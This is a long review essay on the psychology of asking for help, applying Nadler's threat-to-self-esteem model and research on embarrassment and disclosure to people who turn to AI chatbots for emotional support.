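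In another of the studies, 48 Arab and 48 Jewish students took a difficult test and could ask the experimenter for help. Arab students sought less than half as much help from a Jewish experimenter as from an Arab one. Jewish students sought similar amounts from both, although Nadler had expected them to avoid asking the Arab experimenter.

The model can reconcile the Arab students' behaviour with the earlier experiments on individuals, in which people found it hardest to accept help from someone similar. When people think of themselves as individuals, being helped by someone similar invites the most unflattering comparison, but when they think of themselves as members of a group, help from a fellow member doesn't make the group look inferior. A simpler explanation is that the Arab students felt more at ease with an Arab experimenter. The study cannot separate these explanations because it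 did not measure whether the students saw the status difference as legitimate or stable.

In *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (2006), Nadler and Halabi tested the model directly. In the first of four experiments, they told 67 students that they belonged to a group with weaker thinking skills. They told some that this classification was fixed and others that it might change on a second test. Some students then received unrequested answers to four anagrams from a member of the stronger group. Those who received the answers felt worse if their classification might change, averaging 3.20 on a measure of mood, compared with 4.58 if it was fixed. A few students sent notes back to the helper. All three notes from students who had received answers and whose classification might change were versions of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself".

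The second experiment repeated the test with 71 Arab-Israeli school students. Help from a Jewish experimenter lowered their mood more if they had read that the test-score gap between Arabs and Jews was narrowing than if they had read it was constant. With an Arab experimenter, the reported trend made no reliable difference. A third experiment suggested that such help was most unwelcome to students who had just read a passage meant to strengthen their pride in being Arab.

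Only the fourth experiment measured what help people asked for. Nadler and Halabi gave 56 students three unsolvable arithmetic problems and let them choose no help, a hint or the full answer for each. The help would come from a student at a more prestigious school. Some participants had read that their own school was catching up, and some had read an article praising their school. Among those who had read both, nobody asked for the full answer to any problem. On average, they refused help on 1.31 of the three problems and chose a hint on the other 1.69.

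These students were willing to show that they were stuck, since they would ask for a hint. They objected to receiving the answer, which suggests that they disliked depending on someone else, apart from any embarrassment about needing help. But asking for a hint also makes a person look more capable than asking for the answer, so the students may have been protecting their image as well as their independence. Nadler and Halabi's own explanation is that dependence threatens people's social identity, and therefore the self-esteem they draw from belonging to a group.

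These experiments generally supported the main predictions, but they had some gaps. The fourth experiment had only about 14 students in each condition. The experiments that tested perceptions of the hierarchy varied its stability but not its legitimacy. Nadler and Halabi also acknowledge that telling students their school was catching up may have made them think more highly of it. Later research found a similar preference for autonomy-oriented help. In *When intergroup apology is not enough*, an Israeli official apologised to Israeli-Arab students either formally, on behalf of the group, or personally. When status relations were unstable, students who had received the formal apology sought less dependency-oriented help and more autonomy-oriented help from a Jewish student.

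Recipients also draw conclusions about why they are given a particular kind of help. Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, ran three experiments with 677 people. In the first, Chinese participants read that a fictional country had supported China's technology, either mostly with licences and training or mostly with finished products and components. They rated the country's warmth at 5.30 out of 7 if it had given licences and training, and at 3.58 if it had given products. They suspected that the country giving products wanted to protect its own status. In the third experiment, the type of help affected these impressions only when the help was important.

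Nadler and Halabi expect the same process between people of unequal power, such as managers and employees. But a full solution from a superior need not be threatening. *Give a Man a Fish or Teach a Man to Fish* argues that people may not feel inferior when the helper is an expert or has authority over them. Few patients feel belittled when a doctor writes a prescription, presumably because they think the doctor really does know more and don't expect to catch up.

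### Who asks for tools and who asks for solutions?

Some people habitually ask to be taught how to solve a problem (autonomy-oriented help), while others ask someone to solve it for them (dependency-oriented help). In *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* (2017), Komissarouk and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure these tendencies and tested it in five studies with 1,047 people from three cultural populations. Employees who preferred autonomy-oriented help received higher performance ratings from their supervisors.

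People who preferred autonomy-oriented help were more likely to be drawn to rewards and to want to master new skills. People who preferred dependency-oriented help were more likely to be preoccupied with avoiding threats and with not performing worse than others. Perhaps people who fear looking incompetent ask for a full solution, even though it makes them look most dependent, because it ends the difficulty quickly, whereas a lesson gives them another chance to fail in front of the helper.

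These tendencies can also depend on how people see themselves. In three studies reported in *"I" Seek Autonomy, "We" Rely on Each Other*, Komissarouk and Nadler (2014) found that people's view of themselves in relation to others affected the kind of help they sought. A preference for one kind of help doesn't show whether a person will ask at all, so Grinshtain and Harpaz (2023), in *Factors That Shape Helping Relations Between Parents and Teachers*, treated avoidance of help as a third, separate tendency.

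### Different effects on competence and performance at work

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Asking how to fish vs. asking for fish*, compared the two kinds of asking in one field study and three experiments based on imagined situations. Employees who asked for autonomy-oriented help felt more competent, which led to better performance ratings. Employees who asked for dependency-oriented help seemed less competent to their coworkers and therefore received worse ratings.

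Asking to learn therefore improved how employees saw themselves, while asking for a solution hurt how others saw them. Chen says in a University of Illinois press release that asking to learn also improves a person's reputation with coworkers. But according to a summary by the University of Illinois (2021), it did not affect how competent coworkers thought the person was.

The kind of help people ask for also depends on the kind of pressure they face. Employees more often asked for help in order to learn when their work was demanding in a way that offered growth. They more often asked for solutions when they faced obstacles such as red tape, office politics or unclear duties. Asking for a solution is reasonable when there is nothing worth learning from the problem, and it may reflect the situation more than the person.

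Receiving a full solution, known as dependency-oriented help, can also turn people's attention to themselves. *Teach Me Fishing or Give Me the Fish* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 350 employees in China and their supervisors. Employees who received more of this help worried more about how they appeared to colleagues, and those who worried more performed slightly worse. The link between the help and worry was stronger when the helper seemed to mean well. Good intentions may make the help harder to dismiss, since a kind colleague who takes over presumably thinks the recipient needs help.

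The effect on performance was very small. Dependency-oriented help had almost no overall correlation with supervisors' ratings (0.04), and struggling employees may simply receive more of it. Such help also does not always make people feel less competent. Lee, Simon and colleagues found in *When, Why, and for Whom Is Receiving Help Actually Helpful?* that it increased men's sense of competence, though not women's.

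A chance to help someone else may undo some of the damage. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people who had received help then helped another person. Everyone became more confident, but the increase was greatest for those who had received dependency-oriented help, even though they were not repaying the person who had helped them. People who knew in advance that they would help someone were also more comfortable receiving help.

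## What does the theory predict when the helper is a machine?

Applying Nadler's theory to the chatbot the woman opened at midnight means identifying what causes each cost when the helper is human, then asking whether a chatbot shares that feature. The answer is fairly clear for indebtedness and fear of burdening, but much less clear for self-esteem and autonomy.

### How a machine changes each cost

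Asking a person for help exposes a weakness to that person and requires admitting it to oneself. Asking a machine should remove most of the exposure. Shapiro found that people were most willing to seek help when their performance was public but nobody could see them seeking it. A chatbot offers that privacy at any hour. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, propose that advice from AI harms people's perceived competence less and embarrasses them less than advice from a person. They expect the difference to matter for subjects such as sexual health, crimes or mistakes at work.

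People who turn to a machine still have to admit to themselves that they need help. The woman, for example, still has to type that she is upset over something small. Baines and colleagues note that people who seek advice may think less of their own competence even when others think more of it.

Whether the user asks for help or the machine offers it may also matter. Lyman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI, aging well, and accessible digital games*, apply the threat-to-self-esteem model to AI that adapts video games to older players. In the model, a request involves "a public admission of inferiority" and an offer does not, so they argue that a game that adjusts itself should threaten players less than a menu they have to search for help. A chatbot usually waits for the user to type, so the user is still making a request, though a private one.

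Privacy makes it easier to seek help only if people believe they have it. In *Can We Chat Privately?*, Moore, Sanders and Looby surveyed 532 students about a university library's live chat. Each extra point on a five-point scale of anxiety about seeking information raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the chat by 32%, or by 51% with privacy concerns held constant. Privacy concerns had therefore hidden part of the chat's appeal to anxious students. Librarians staff the chat, so the survey is about seeking help at a distance, not from a machine. But someone who fears a data leak could also find it harder to confide in a chatbot than in a discreet friend.

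Users should feel almost no indebtedness to a chatbot. Nadler defines helping as voluntary behaviour that benefits a person in need without the expectation of a tangible return, which excludes economic transactions. A chatbot subscription is such a transaction, and few people feel they owe a favour to something they pay for. Nobody can return a favour to a chatbot, but this matters only if users feel indebted to it. If they don't, the 1985 finding that people with high self-esteem asked for help least when they could not return the favour does not imply that they would avoid asking a chatbot.

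Fear of burdening the helper should almost disappear, because talking to a chatbot doesn't keep anyone awake. This advantage over human helpers also grows with repeated use, since even a fifth conversation in a week doesn't impose on anyone.

A chatbot should reduce some parts of autonomy threat but not others. The woman can ignore its draft apology without offending anyone, so she has less reason for reactance. She also keeps control of the quarrel, because a chatbot that only talks cannot phone her sister without her knowledge. But a finished apology creates the same dependence whoever wrote it, and the chatbot will write another whenever she asks. Lyman and colleagues cite a study in which older adults worried that voice assistants would make them lazier and less independent in looking after their health. For people who notice this dependence, a machine could threaten autonomy as much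 as a friend does, or more.

### Unlike the user, but with vast resources

The theory makes conflicting predictions about how a chatbot's help affects self-esteem. Fisher and Nadler (1974) found that aid from a dissimilar person made recipients feel better about themselves, and a chatbot is about as dissimilar as a helper can be. But in their 1976 stock market experiment, aid from a partner with plentiful resources made recipients feel worse, and a chatbot has more information and time than any friend.

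Social comparison theory might resolve the conflict. Recipients could compare themselves with the rich partner, but people don't feel slow because a car is faster than they are. If they think of a chatbot as they think of a car, its greater resources won't make them feel inferior. But recipients in 1976 may instead have disliked depending on anyone so much better off. In that case, a chatbot's resources would be threatening even if it was nothing like the user.

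Dissimilar helpers can also be hard to ask. In *Asking a child for help*, Druian and De Paulo (1977) gave 26 college-age participants a spelling test. About half could ask a child for help, and the rest could ask an adult their own age. The researchers presented both helpers as equally good spellers, yet participants asked the child less often, apparently because asking a social inferior was embarrassing. The sample was tiny, but a chatbot user could feel the same embarrassment about needing comfort from a computer program.

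A machine could lower or raise the threat to self-esteem, depending on whether the user sees it as a tool, a superior or an inferior. The theory does not predict which view people will take. The cost hypothesis assumes that most see it as a tool.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose people choose the source of support with the greatest estimated benefit after subtracting the costs of asking. Nadler makes a similar argument about groups, which accept full solutions when the benefit outweighs the cost of dependence.

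The numbers here are invented. Messaging her friend would bring the woman a benefit of 8, at a cost of 4 to her self-esteem, 2 in fear of being a burden and 1 to her autonomy. Messaging the AI would bring a benefit of 5 at a total cost of 1.

| Situation | Balance for the friend | Balance for the AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend awake, self-esteem cost 4 | 8 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | AI |
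| Friend awake, self-esteem cost 0.5 | 8 − 0.5 − 2 − 1 = 4.5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Friend |
| Friend asleep, self-esteem cost 4 | Not available | 5 − 1 = 4 | AI |
| Friend asleep, self-esteem cost 0.5 | Not available | 5 − 1 = 4 | AI |

While the friend is awake, the woman picks the AI if the cost to her self-esteem is above 1 and the friend if it is below 1. When the friend is asleep, she picks the AI whatever her costs are. Her use of a chatbot therefore isn't enough to show that she was avoiding the cost of asking her friend, since she may have had no way to reach her.

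What the AI replaces also depends on the self-esteem cost. Without the AI, the woman would have messaged her friend at a cost of 4, because the balance would have been positive, at 1. At a cost of 6, the balance would have been −1, so she would have told nobody.

Repeated requests make the AI still more attractive. If the burden cost rises by 1 with each message in the same week, even at a self-esteem cost of 0.5 the friend's balance falls from 4.5 to 3.5 by the second message, and the woman switches to the AI.

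Access is one rival explanation for her choice, as the example of the sleeping friend shows. Loneliness is another, because a person with no close friends has nobody to message at any hour. The third is how good she expects the support to be. If she expected a benefit of only 4 from her friend, she would favor the AI by 4 to 0.5 even at the lower self-esteem cost.

### Prediction 1: people for whom asking others costs more choose AI more

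The cost hypothesis predicts that, among people with a willing friend available, those who dread asking for help will take more of their problems to AI than those who ask easily. Finding no such difference would be evidence against it.

The prediction has to be tested on people who have a friend they could turn to, because loneliness predicts the same pattern. People who never confide in anyone may end up with few close friends and use AI for lack of anyone else. Researchers can compare people who have the same number of confidants, but it would be more convincing to make it easier to ask a friend, perhaps by having the friend offer to listen, and see whether people then choose the friend. Some people who find it hard to ask a friend for help may avoid chatbots too, if what they fear most is admitting a weakness to themselves.

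### Prediction 2: the effect is largest for embarrassing or ego-central problems

If a marriage counsellor and an accountant each have the same quarrel with a spouse, the counsellor has more to lose by telling a friend and so should be more inclined to turn to AI. This prediction is based on Nadler's 1987 anagram experiment. The prediction would be less plausible if dread of asking for help pushed people towards AI as strongly for trivial problems as for shameful ones.

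Perceived quality could produce the same result, because people may expect a chatbot to know more than their friends do about topics such as sexually transmitted infections. It could also hide a real effect, because many embarrassing problems are emotional, and Baines and colleagues report that people often prefer human advisers in emotional situations. Comparing the counsellor with the accountant avoids this second problem because the quarrel is equally upsetting for both, although the counsellor may also have a low opinion of friends' advice.

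### Prediction 3: people with high self-esteem shift most

In the experiments by Nadler and by Tessler and Schwartz, people with high self-esteem were especially reluctant to seek help with ego-central tasks. If a machine removes the threat to self-esteem, these people should differ most in what they will ask an AI and what they will ask a person. They need not be the heaviest users, since people with low self-esteem may have more troubles to talk about.

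If people with low self-esteem shift as much as confident people, or more, that would contradict the prediction and support the vulnerability explanation, in which each sign of inadequacy hurts them more. Loneliness is a less plausible alternative explanation here, because there is no obvious reason for confident people to be lonelier. Perceived quality is more plausible, because confident people may trust themselves to spot a chatbot's bad advice and so expect more from it.

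This prediction can also conflict with the first. If most people who say they dread asking have low self-esteem, a survey is unlikely to support both predictions.

### Prediction 4: the threat returns as the machine becomes more humanlike

A machine with a face and a personality is more like the user and may feel like an audience. The Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* describes two experiments by Daeun Park, Sara Kim and Ke Zhang in which people solved word puzzles with hints from an on-screen computer. In the first, with 187 participants, those who believed that intelligence is fixed felt more embarrassed if the computer had a face and a speech bubble. In the second, 171 students chose whether to take the hints. Those who had just read that intelligence is fixed took fewer hints and got more answers wrong with the humanlike computer than with the plain one. The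 face made no difference to students who had read that intelligence can change. Kim, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), attributes the reluctance to a feeling that someone rather than something is helping.

A machine helper may also reduce people's sense of autonomy. Across six experiments, Kim, Chen and Zhang (2016) found that people enjoyed games less with a humanlike helper, and attributed this to a reduced feeling of autonomy (*Anthropomorphized helpers undermine autonomy and enjoyment in computer games*). But people want to succeed at puzzles and games by themselves more than they want to get through a bereavement by themselves.

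The prediction fails for companion AI if people feel no more embarrassed or controlled when they confide in a humanlike version than in a plain version of the same system. Amount of use is a poor test. In the worked example, a warm persona might double the AI's cost to 2 but raise its benefit to 7, so the balance rises from 4 to 5 and the woman uses it more despite the greater threat. Use could also fall as predicted without people feeling judged, because, as Baines and colleagues note, a chatbot that seems almost but not quite human can put people off.

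### Prediction 5: help that does not threaten gives no push towards self-help, so asking repeats

In Fisher and Nadler's stock market experiment, the recipients who felt better about the aid did less to help themselves afterwards. If help from AI is similarly comfortable, users should put less effort into coping alone and come back with the next problem. The prediction would be wrong if people who found AI help comfortable later tried as hard to cope alone as people who found it uncomfortable, or came back no more often with similar problems.

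All three rival explanations also predict that people will return, because the chatbot is always available, lonely people still have nobody else, and good advice is worth having again. Repeated use is therefore weak evidence for the theory. How much effort people make between requests is more informative but still ambiguous, since someone who has received good advice may have less left to do. Researchers could give everyone the same advice, vary only how threatening it feels, and then measure how long people work on a new problem before asking for help.

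This prediction depends more than the others on how people view the machine's resources. If they react to a chatbot as participants reacted to the rich partner, its help should make them feel worse and more inclined to cope alone.

### Prediction 6: people who value autonomy ask AI for tools, while others ask for solutions or soothing

A friend often decides what kind of help to give, as the woman's friend did by sending a finished apology. A chatbot will suggest ways to think about the quarrel, write the apology or offer comfort, depending largely on what the user types. Because users have little debt or burden to consider, their requests should reflect how much they mind depending on the helper. Lyman and colleagues mention a study in which older adults wanted a chatbot to teach them to think critically about health misinformation, not just protect them from it.

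The prediction would be wrong if people who value their independence asked AI for finished solutions as often as everyone else does. This could happen if they see a chatbot the way most people see a calculator, which does the whole sum without making them feel dependent.

Perceived quality is again a rival explanation, because people who ask for tools may think that a chatbot explains well but writes bad apologies. Loneliness could explain requests for soothing, since someone with nobody to talk to may want company however much they value autonomy. Access also matters when time is short, since a person who has to reply to her sister in five minutes will probably ask for the finished message even if she would rather learn to write it herself.

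## Does asking a machine feel less threatening than asking a person?

Researchers can test two of the predictions fairly directly by changing the helper while keeping the problem the same. Prediction 2 is that people favour AI most when a problem is embarrassing or ego-central, and prediction 4 is that the threat returns as the machine becomes more humanlike. Some researchers have measured how embarrassed people feel or how harshly they expect the helper to judge them. Others have measured how much people reveal, which turns out to be distinct from embarrassment and expected judgment.

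### Embarrassing purchases and careless debts

Even someone shopping for medicine alone at home may care who answers their questions. *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, people imagined buying a remedy for either diarrhoea or hay fever, and chose between an online pharmacy with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. The packages were identical except for the label. More than 80% of those buying the diarrhoea remedy preferred the chatbot pharmacy, but those buying the hay fever remedy had no such preference.

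In another of the experiments, a dating app's matchmaking agent asked people sensitive questions, such as about their body shape. People revealed more when the agent was clearly a chatbot than when it was human.

*Avoiding embarrassment online*, by Jin, Walker and Reczek, attributes the results of their experiments to how much mind people ascribe to the helper, meaning how far they believe it can think and feel. A pharmacist may privately find a customer disgusting, but most people believe a chatbot has no private opinions, so they have less to be embarrassed about. This explanation fits the threat-to-self-esteem model.

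Financial advice is closer to emotional support, because the client has to explain what went wrong. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* summarises three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In the first, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and others that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human adviser when the cause was beyond their control, but to an AI when it was embarrassing.

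Better advice from AI probably doesn't explain the reversal, because people generally rated human advisers as more competent. Competence still mattered, though. In a second experiment, with 744 people, the researchers varied how embarrassing the problem was and how skilled each adviser seemed. People chose the AI if either the problem was very embarrassing or the AI seemed very skilled.

The third experiment recorded what people did rather than what they said they would prefer. Participants described a real financial or technical problem that embarrassed them, and the researchers paid them more for revealing more. Participants tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% of the time when writing to an AI. People make excuses when they care what the listener thinks of them, so the gap suggests that participants worried less about the AI's opinion. They still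 worried somewhat, or they would have had no reason to justify themselves to it.

A grieving person might need a listener to understand how they feel, but a customer buying a cream doesn't need that from a pharmacist. *Why shoppers prefer chatbots for embarrassing purchases* (Jin, 2025) acknowledges that its experiments covered only everyday products that are easy to imagine being embarrassed about. Jin expects similar results where people fear being stereotyped, such as when a woman asks for a car repair quote, but says this still needs testing.

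### Telling a chatbot or a stranger about an emotional experience

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 participants. People recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, then rated what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with a human stranger.

On average, participants expected the stranger to be more judgmental than the AI, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.71. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one. They also expected the stranger to be more supportive (d = 0.43). When they had to choose, about two thirds preferred to talk to the AI.

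People who chose the AI expected the stranger to be far more judgmental than the AI (d = 1.17), while people who chose the stranger expected no difference. Fear of judgment was the second-best predictor of what people chose, slightly behind the amount of support they expected. The study measured these expectations without trying to change them, so the fear may not have caused the choice.

In two of the studies, participants then had a five-minute text conversation about their experience with a randomly assigned listener, either another participant or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers told both the human and AI listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

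People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02). Those who talked to the AI also found it less judgmental than expected, but the difference was smaller (d = 0.50). Before the conversation, 62% of those who then talked to a stranger had wanted the AI. Afterwards, 45.5% said they would choose the AI over a stranger next time. Among those who talked to the AI, the share who preferred it barely changed, from 68% to 70%.

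Much of the threat therefore seems to lie in anticipation. Zhao found a similar error with everyday requests. People who never confide in anyone don't discover such mistakes. If five minutes with a kind stranger can remove much of the fear, some of AI's advantage depends on people not trying to confide in a person.

The human listener was always a stranger. A friend might be more threatening, because she could meet the woman's sister or bring up the quarrel at dinner next month, or less threatening, because the woman knows from experience that she is kind. Participants could also recall a happy experience, which they would have had less reason to hide.

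### Feeling less judged is different from revealing more

Several experiments suggest that people who feel less judged often don't open up more. The amount people reveal may therefore be a poor measure of how threatened they feel.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor face to face, a doctor by text, or a chatbot. Everyone read the same conversation, which ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that other people didn't. People who imagined the chatbot were less willing to disclose private information than those who imagined the doctor in person, with average ratings of 3.85 and 4.78 (d = 0.59). They also did not feel significantly less inhibited.

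The comparison with the doctor who wrote by text is less informative because many participants may not have believed that the doctor was human. They tended to agree that this doctor was a machine, with an average rating of 5.12 out of 7. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.23 in this condition, which was not reliably different from the chatbot condition.

Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust of medical AI outweighed any relief at not being judged, but they did not measure trust. People may instead have seen little point in telling a chatbot about hearing voices, because that calls for a doctor. The woman at midnight may feel the same about a problem that only her sister can resolve.

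*Digital Confessions* (2024), an earlier experiment with 286 people, measured fear of judgement and trust separately. It compared human and chatbot conversation partners, each with high or low empathy. Participants feared judgement less with the chatbot and trusted the human more, but they reported equally intimate disclosures to both. Only their sense of anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were.

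Research on robots is similarly mixed, and suggests that people can be more relaxed with a machine and still tell it less. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes one study in which people shared more information with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which they felt less tense with a robot. In the second study, people with more social anxiety also became less anxious.

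In other situations, people do reveal more to a machine. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites a study in which members of the armed forces reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual human interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment. They may worry that an official assessment will affect their careers, so the difference could depend more on where the answers go than on who asks the questions.

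The same paper warns that easier disclosure to AI doesn't mean people have become less ashamed of their problems. They may tell a chatbot about their depression and go on hiding it from everyone they know. In Nadler's terms, the chatbot would then have lowered the cost of one request for help without making it easier to ask a person next time.

For testing the cost hypothesis, how judged people feel is a better measure of threat than how much they reveal, because what they reveal also depends on trust, anonymity and whether they think the listener can do anything about the problem.

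### Why people might feel judged by a computer

Before ChatGPT existed, marketing researchers found that people were less willing to use a chatbot for embarrassing searches. In *The Effect of Anticipated Embarrassment on the Preference for Using Chatbots*, Sengupta, Chatterjee and Parker (2021) showed participants a picture of a chatbot called Emma and asked how likely they would be to use it for various searches. In one experiment, 398 people imagined looking for a product that prevents sexually transmitted diseases, and for instructions on assembling furniture. They rated their likelihood of using Emma at 5.21 for the first search and 6.64 for the second, on a nine-point scale. For a plain search bar, the ratings were 6.32 and 6.99, a difference about half as large.

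This is consistent with the pharmacy experiments because the alternatives were different. A chatbot can be less embarrassing than a pharmacist but more embarrassing than a search bar. The effect may also require strong embarrassment. When 245 people chose a product from a list and imagined shopping for it, they were less likely to ask Emma about highly embarrassing products than about mildly embarrassing ones (4.44 and 5.65). Their likelihood of asking about products that didn't embarrass them at all was in between, at 5.26, perhaps because they knew more about those products and needed less help.

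Lagnajita Chatterjee, one of the researchers, had expected people to feel safe with a chatbot. In Sheehan's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal*, Chatterjee says that across nine studies people consistently avoided humanlike chatbots for embarrassing topics because they feared being judged, even though they knew the chatbot was not a person. The search bar experiment casts doubt on this explanation, because participants who could use the chatbot did not expect to be significantly more embarrassed than those who could use the search bar. They may just have disliked the idea of a conversation when a few typed words would do.

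In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues developed the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, according to which people automatically apply the rules of human interaction to machines. The theory offers an explanation for why people would care what a computer thinks. As Heyselaar (2023) describes the reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, only living creatures, and mostly humans, behaved socially for most of human evolution, so the brain treats any social behaviour as coming from a living creature. Because the response is unconscious, knowing that a computer has no feelings shouldn't prevent it.

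The best-known evidence is an experiment on politeness published in 1994. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some participants rated the lesson on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to be kinder about an interviewer's work when the interviewer asks them about it, and the participants behaved as though this applied to computers.

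The comparison involved only 20 people. When Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people in 2022, the average was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. If so, chatbots should gradually become less threatening, and people already used to them may feel less judged than Sengupta and colleagues' participants did.

But a desktop computer that refers to itself as "this computer" is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that asks how someone's day went. Heyselaar also notes that participants might have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite to both. There is some evidence that familiarity can make a machine seem more social, not less. *Coping with Emotional Distress* describes an experiment in which people who talked to a robot ten times over five weeks came to see it as more social and disclosed more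 to it over time.

### When a human name or face changes the response

Sengupta and colleagues' theory implies that giving a chatbot a human name and face can make it more threatening. Jin and colleagues tested this with shoppers. When a chatbot had human characteristics, shoppers who worried about the impression they made saw it as having more of a mind and responded less favourably, even though they knew it was a chatbot. When it was unclear whether they were dealing with a chatbot or a human, these shoppers were also more likely to assume it was a human, which let them protect themselves in case it was.

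In 2018 word-puzzle experiments described by the Association for Psychological Science, a humanlike helper put off only people who saw intelligence as fixed. The abstract of the original paper, *Don’t Want to Look Dumb?*, reports that numerous studies have found that people seek more help from a computer with humanlike features in situations that don't involve achievement. Telling someone about a quarrel is not normally a test of ability, so humanlike features might make it easier. But it could become a test for a person who believes that some people are simply good at relationships and others aren't.

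*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, even though most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, according to Dolan (2025) in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. This looks like the automatic response that Nass and colleagues described.

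A sample of 22 is too small to settle much. Each person talked to both chatbots, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups, but the margin of error on an average difference would still be roughly plus or minus 0.44 standard deviations. If the measured difference were 0.5 standard deviations, the true one could be almost zero or nearly twice as large. The researchers also compared many outcomes, and some favoured D12, which participants rated as slightly friendlier and answered with more emotion. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, says the effects are not dramatic and wants to repeat the study with a larger sample.

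A larger study found that labelling a partner as human also affects how close people feel to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 492 people, who exchanged personal questions and answers by text with a partner whose answers came from either a human or a language model. When discussing emotional topics, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. This advantage seems to have arisen because the AI's answers contained more self-disclosure.

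Shoppers avoid humanlike chatbots while people in conversation open up to them, and the topics may explain the difference. Warren-Smith and colleagues' chatbots asked about fairly neutral matters such as work, health and personal goals, so participants had little to be ashamed of and may have enjoyed the sense of company. The dating app asked about body shape, and people told a plain chatbot more than a humanlike one. A human persona may therefore feel threatening mainly when people have something to hide. This is a guess, because no experiment reviewed here varied both the persona and the topic of an emotional conversation.

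### Ashamed of asking a machine

Using AI for support can itself be embarrassing. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support in April 2024. Almost all found it at least a little helpful, and many described feeling safe or relieved. But some felt awkward or silly, and some were ashamed of needing a computer program for comfort. One 23-year-old "felt like a loser" for talking to something that wasn't sentient.

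This woman was hurt by what using ChatGPT seemed to imply about her, perhaps that she had nobody better to talk to. She had no reason to think that it looked down on her. Jin and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this kind of shame, because the shame gets worse when people ascribe less mind to the chatbot. A helper with no mind can't judge anyone, but it may also seem a pathetic thing to confide in, rather like the child in Druian and De Paulo's spelling test.

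Luo and colleagues suggest that AI could help people avoid the stigma of seeking help but create a new stigma around using AI, with people using it secretly and worrying about what society would think. The woman who quarrelled with her sister would then have both the quarrel and her use of the chatbot to hide from her friend.

The survey can't show how common the feeling is. Luo and colleagues left out people who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice, so the survey misses anyone who felt ashamed and stopped that early. The answers are also from early 2024, when fewer people used AI this way. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of people now do. If attribution theory is right, the shame may fade as more people use AI for support. It could also persist, since some people still prefer not to say that they met their partner on a dating app, even though millions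 use them.

### How far the evidence supports predictions 2 and 4

The part of prediction 2 about embarrassment has good support. The debt experiment is the most convincing test, because the problem stayed the same while its cause became more shameful, and people shifted toward the AI even though they thought human advisers were more competent. The pharmacy experiment shows the same pattern with a different kind of problem. But both experiments used imagined situations, and neither involved a need for comfort. Shi and colleagues used real emotional experiences and found that people who chose AI expected much less judgement from it, but they did not vary how embarrassing the experience was.

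The part about ego-central problems remains untested, because frivolous spending embarrasses most people, whatever their self-image is based on. To test it, researchers would need to compare how much people such as the marriage counsellor and the accountant dread asking for help.

Prediction 4 holds for some people in shops and on tests of ability, but it is doubtful for companion AI. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 can write much like a sympathetic person, yet people who confided in them afterward thought AI was less judgmental than they had expected. Fluent, warm conversation evidently doesn't bring back much of the threat. A name, a face or a voice might, especially when people discuss something shameful.

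## Do people who find it costly to ask others turn to AI more?

In the experiments on embarrassing purchases and debts, people's preferences moved towards AI when researchers changed the problem. Prediction 1 is about differences between people. If it is right, those who dread asking for help will take more of their problems to AI than others do, even when a friend would gladly listen.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys taken at a single point in time, often of people who already use AI. Some of these surveys also ask about obstacles to seeing a therapist, but a therapist is a paid stranger, so the answers are weaker evidence of what stops people from messaging a friend. A good test would include people who never use AI, measure how much each person dreads asking a friend, and track where they take their problems over several months.

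### Shame about therapy among users of Ash

Ash is a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for emotional support. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to an email survey from 395 Ash users who had written comments about therapy. Two coders recorded whether each person mentioned shame or stigma, difficulty accessing a therapist, or cost. Seventy-four people mentioned shame or stigma, which included embarrassment, fear of judgement and difficulty admitting a need for help. One wrote, "I'm embarrassed. Guys should have it together."

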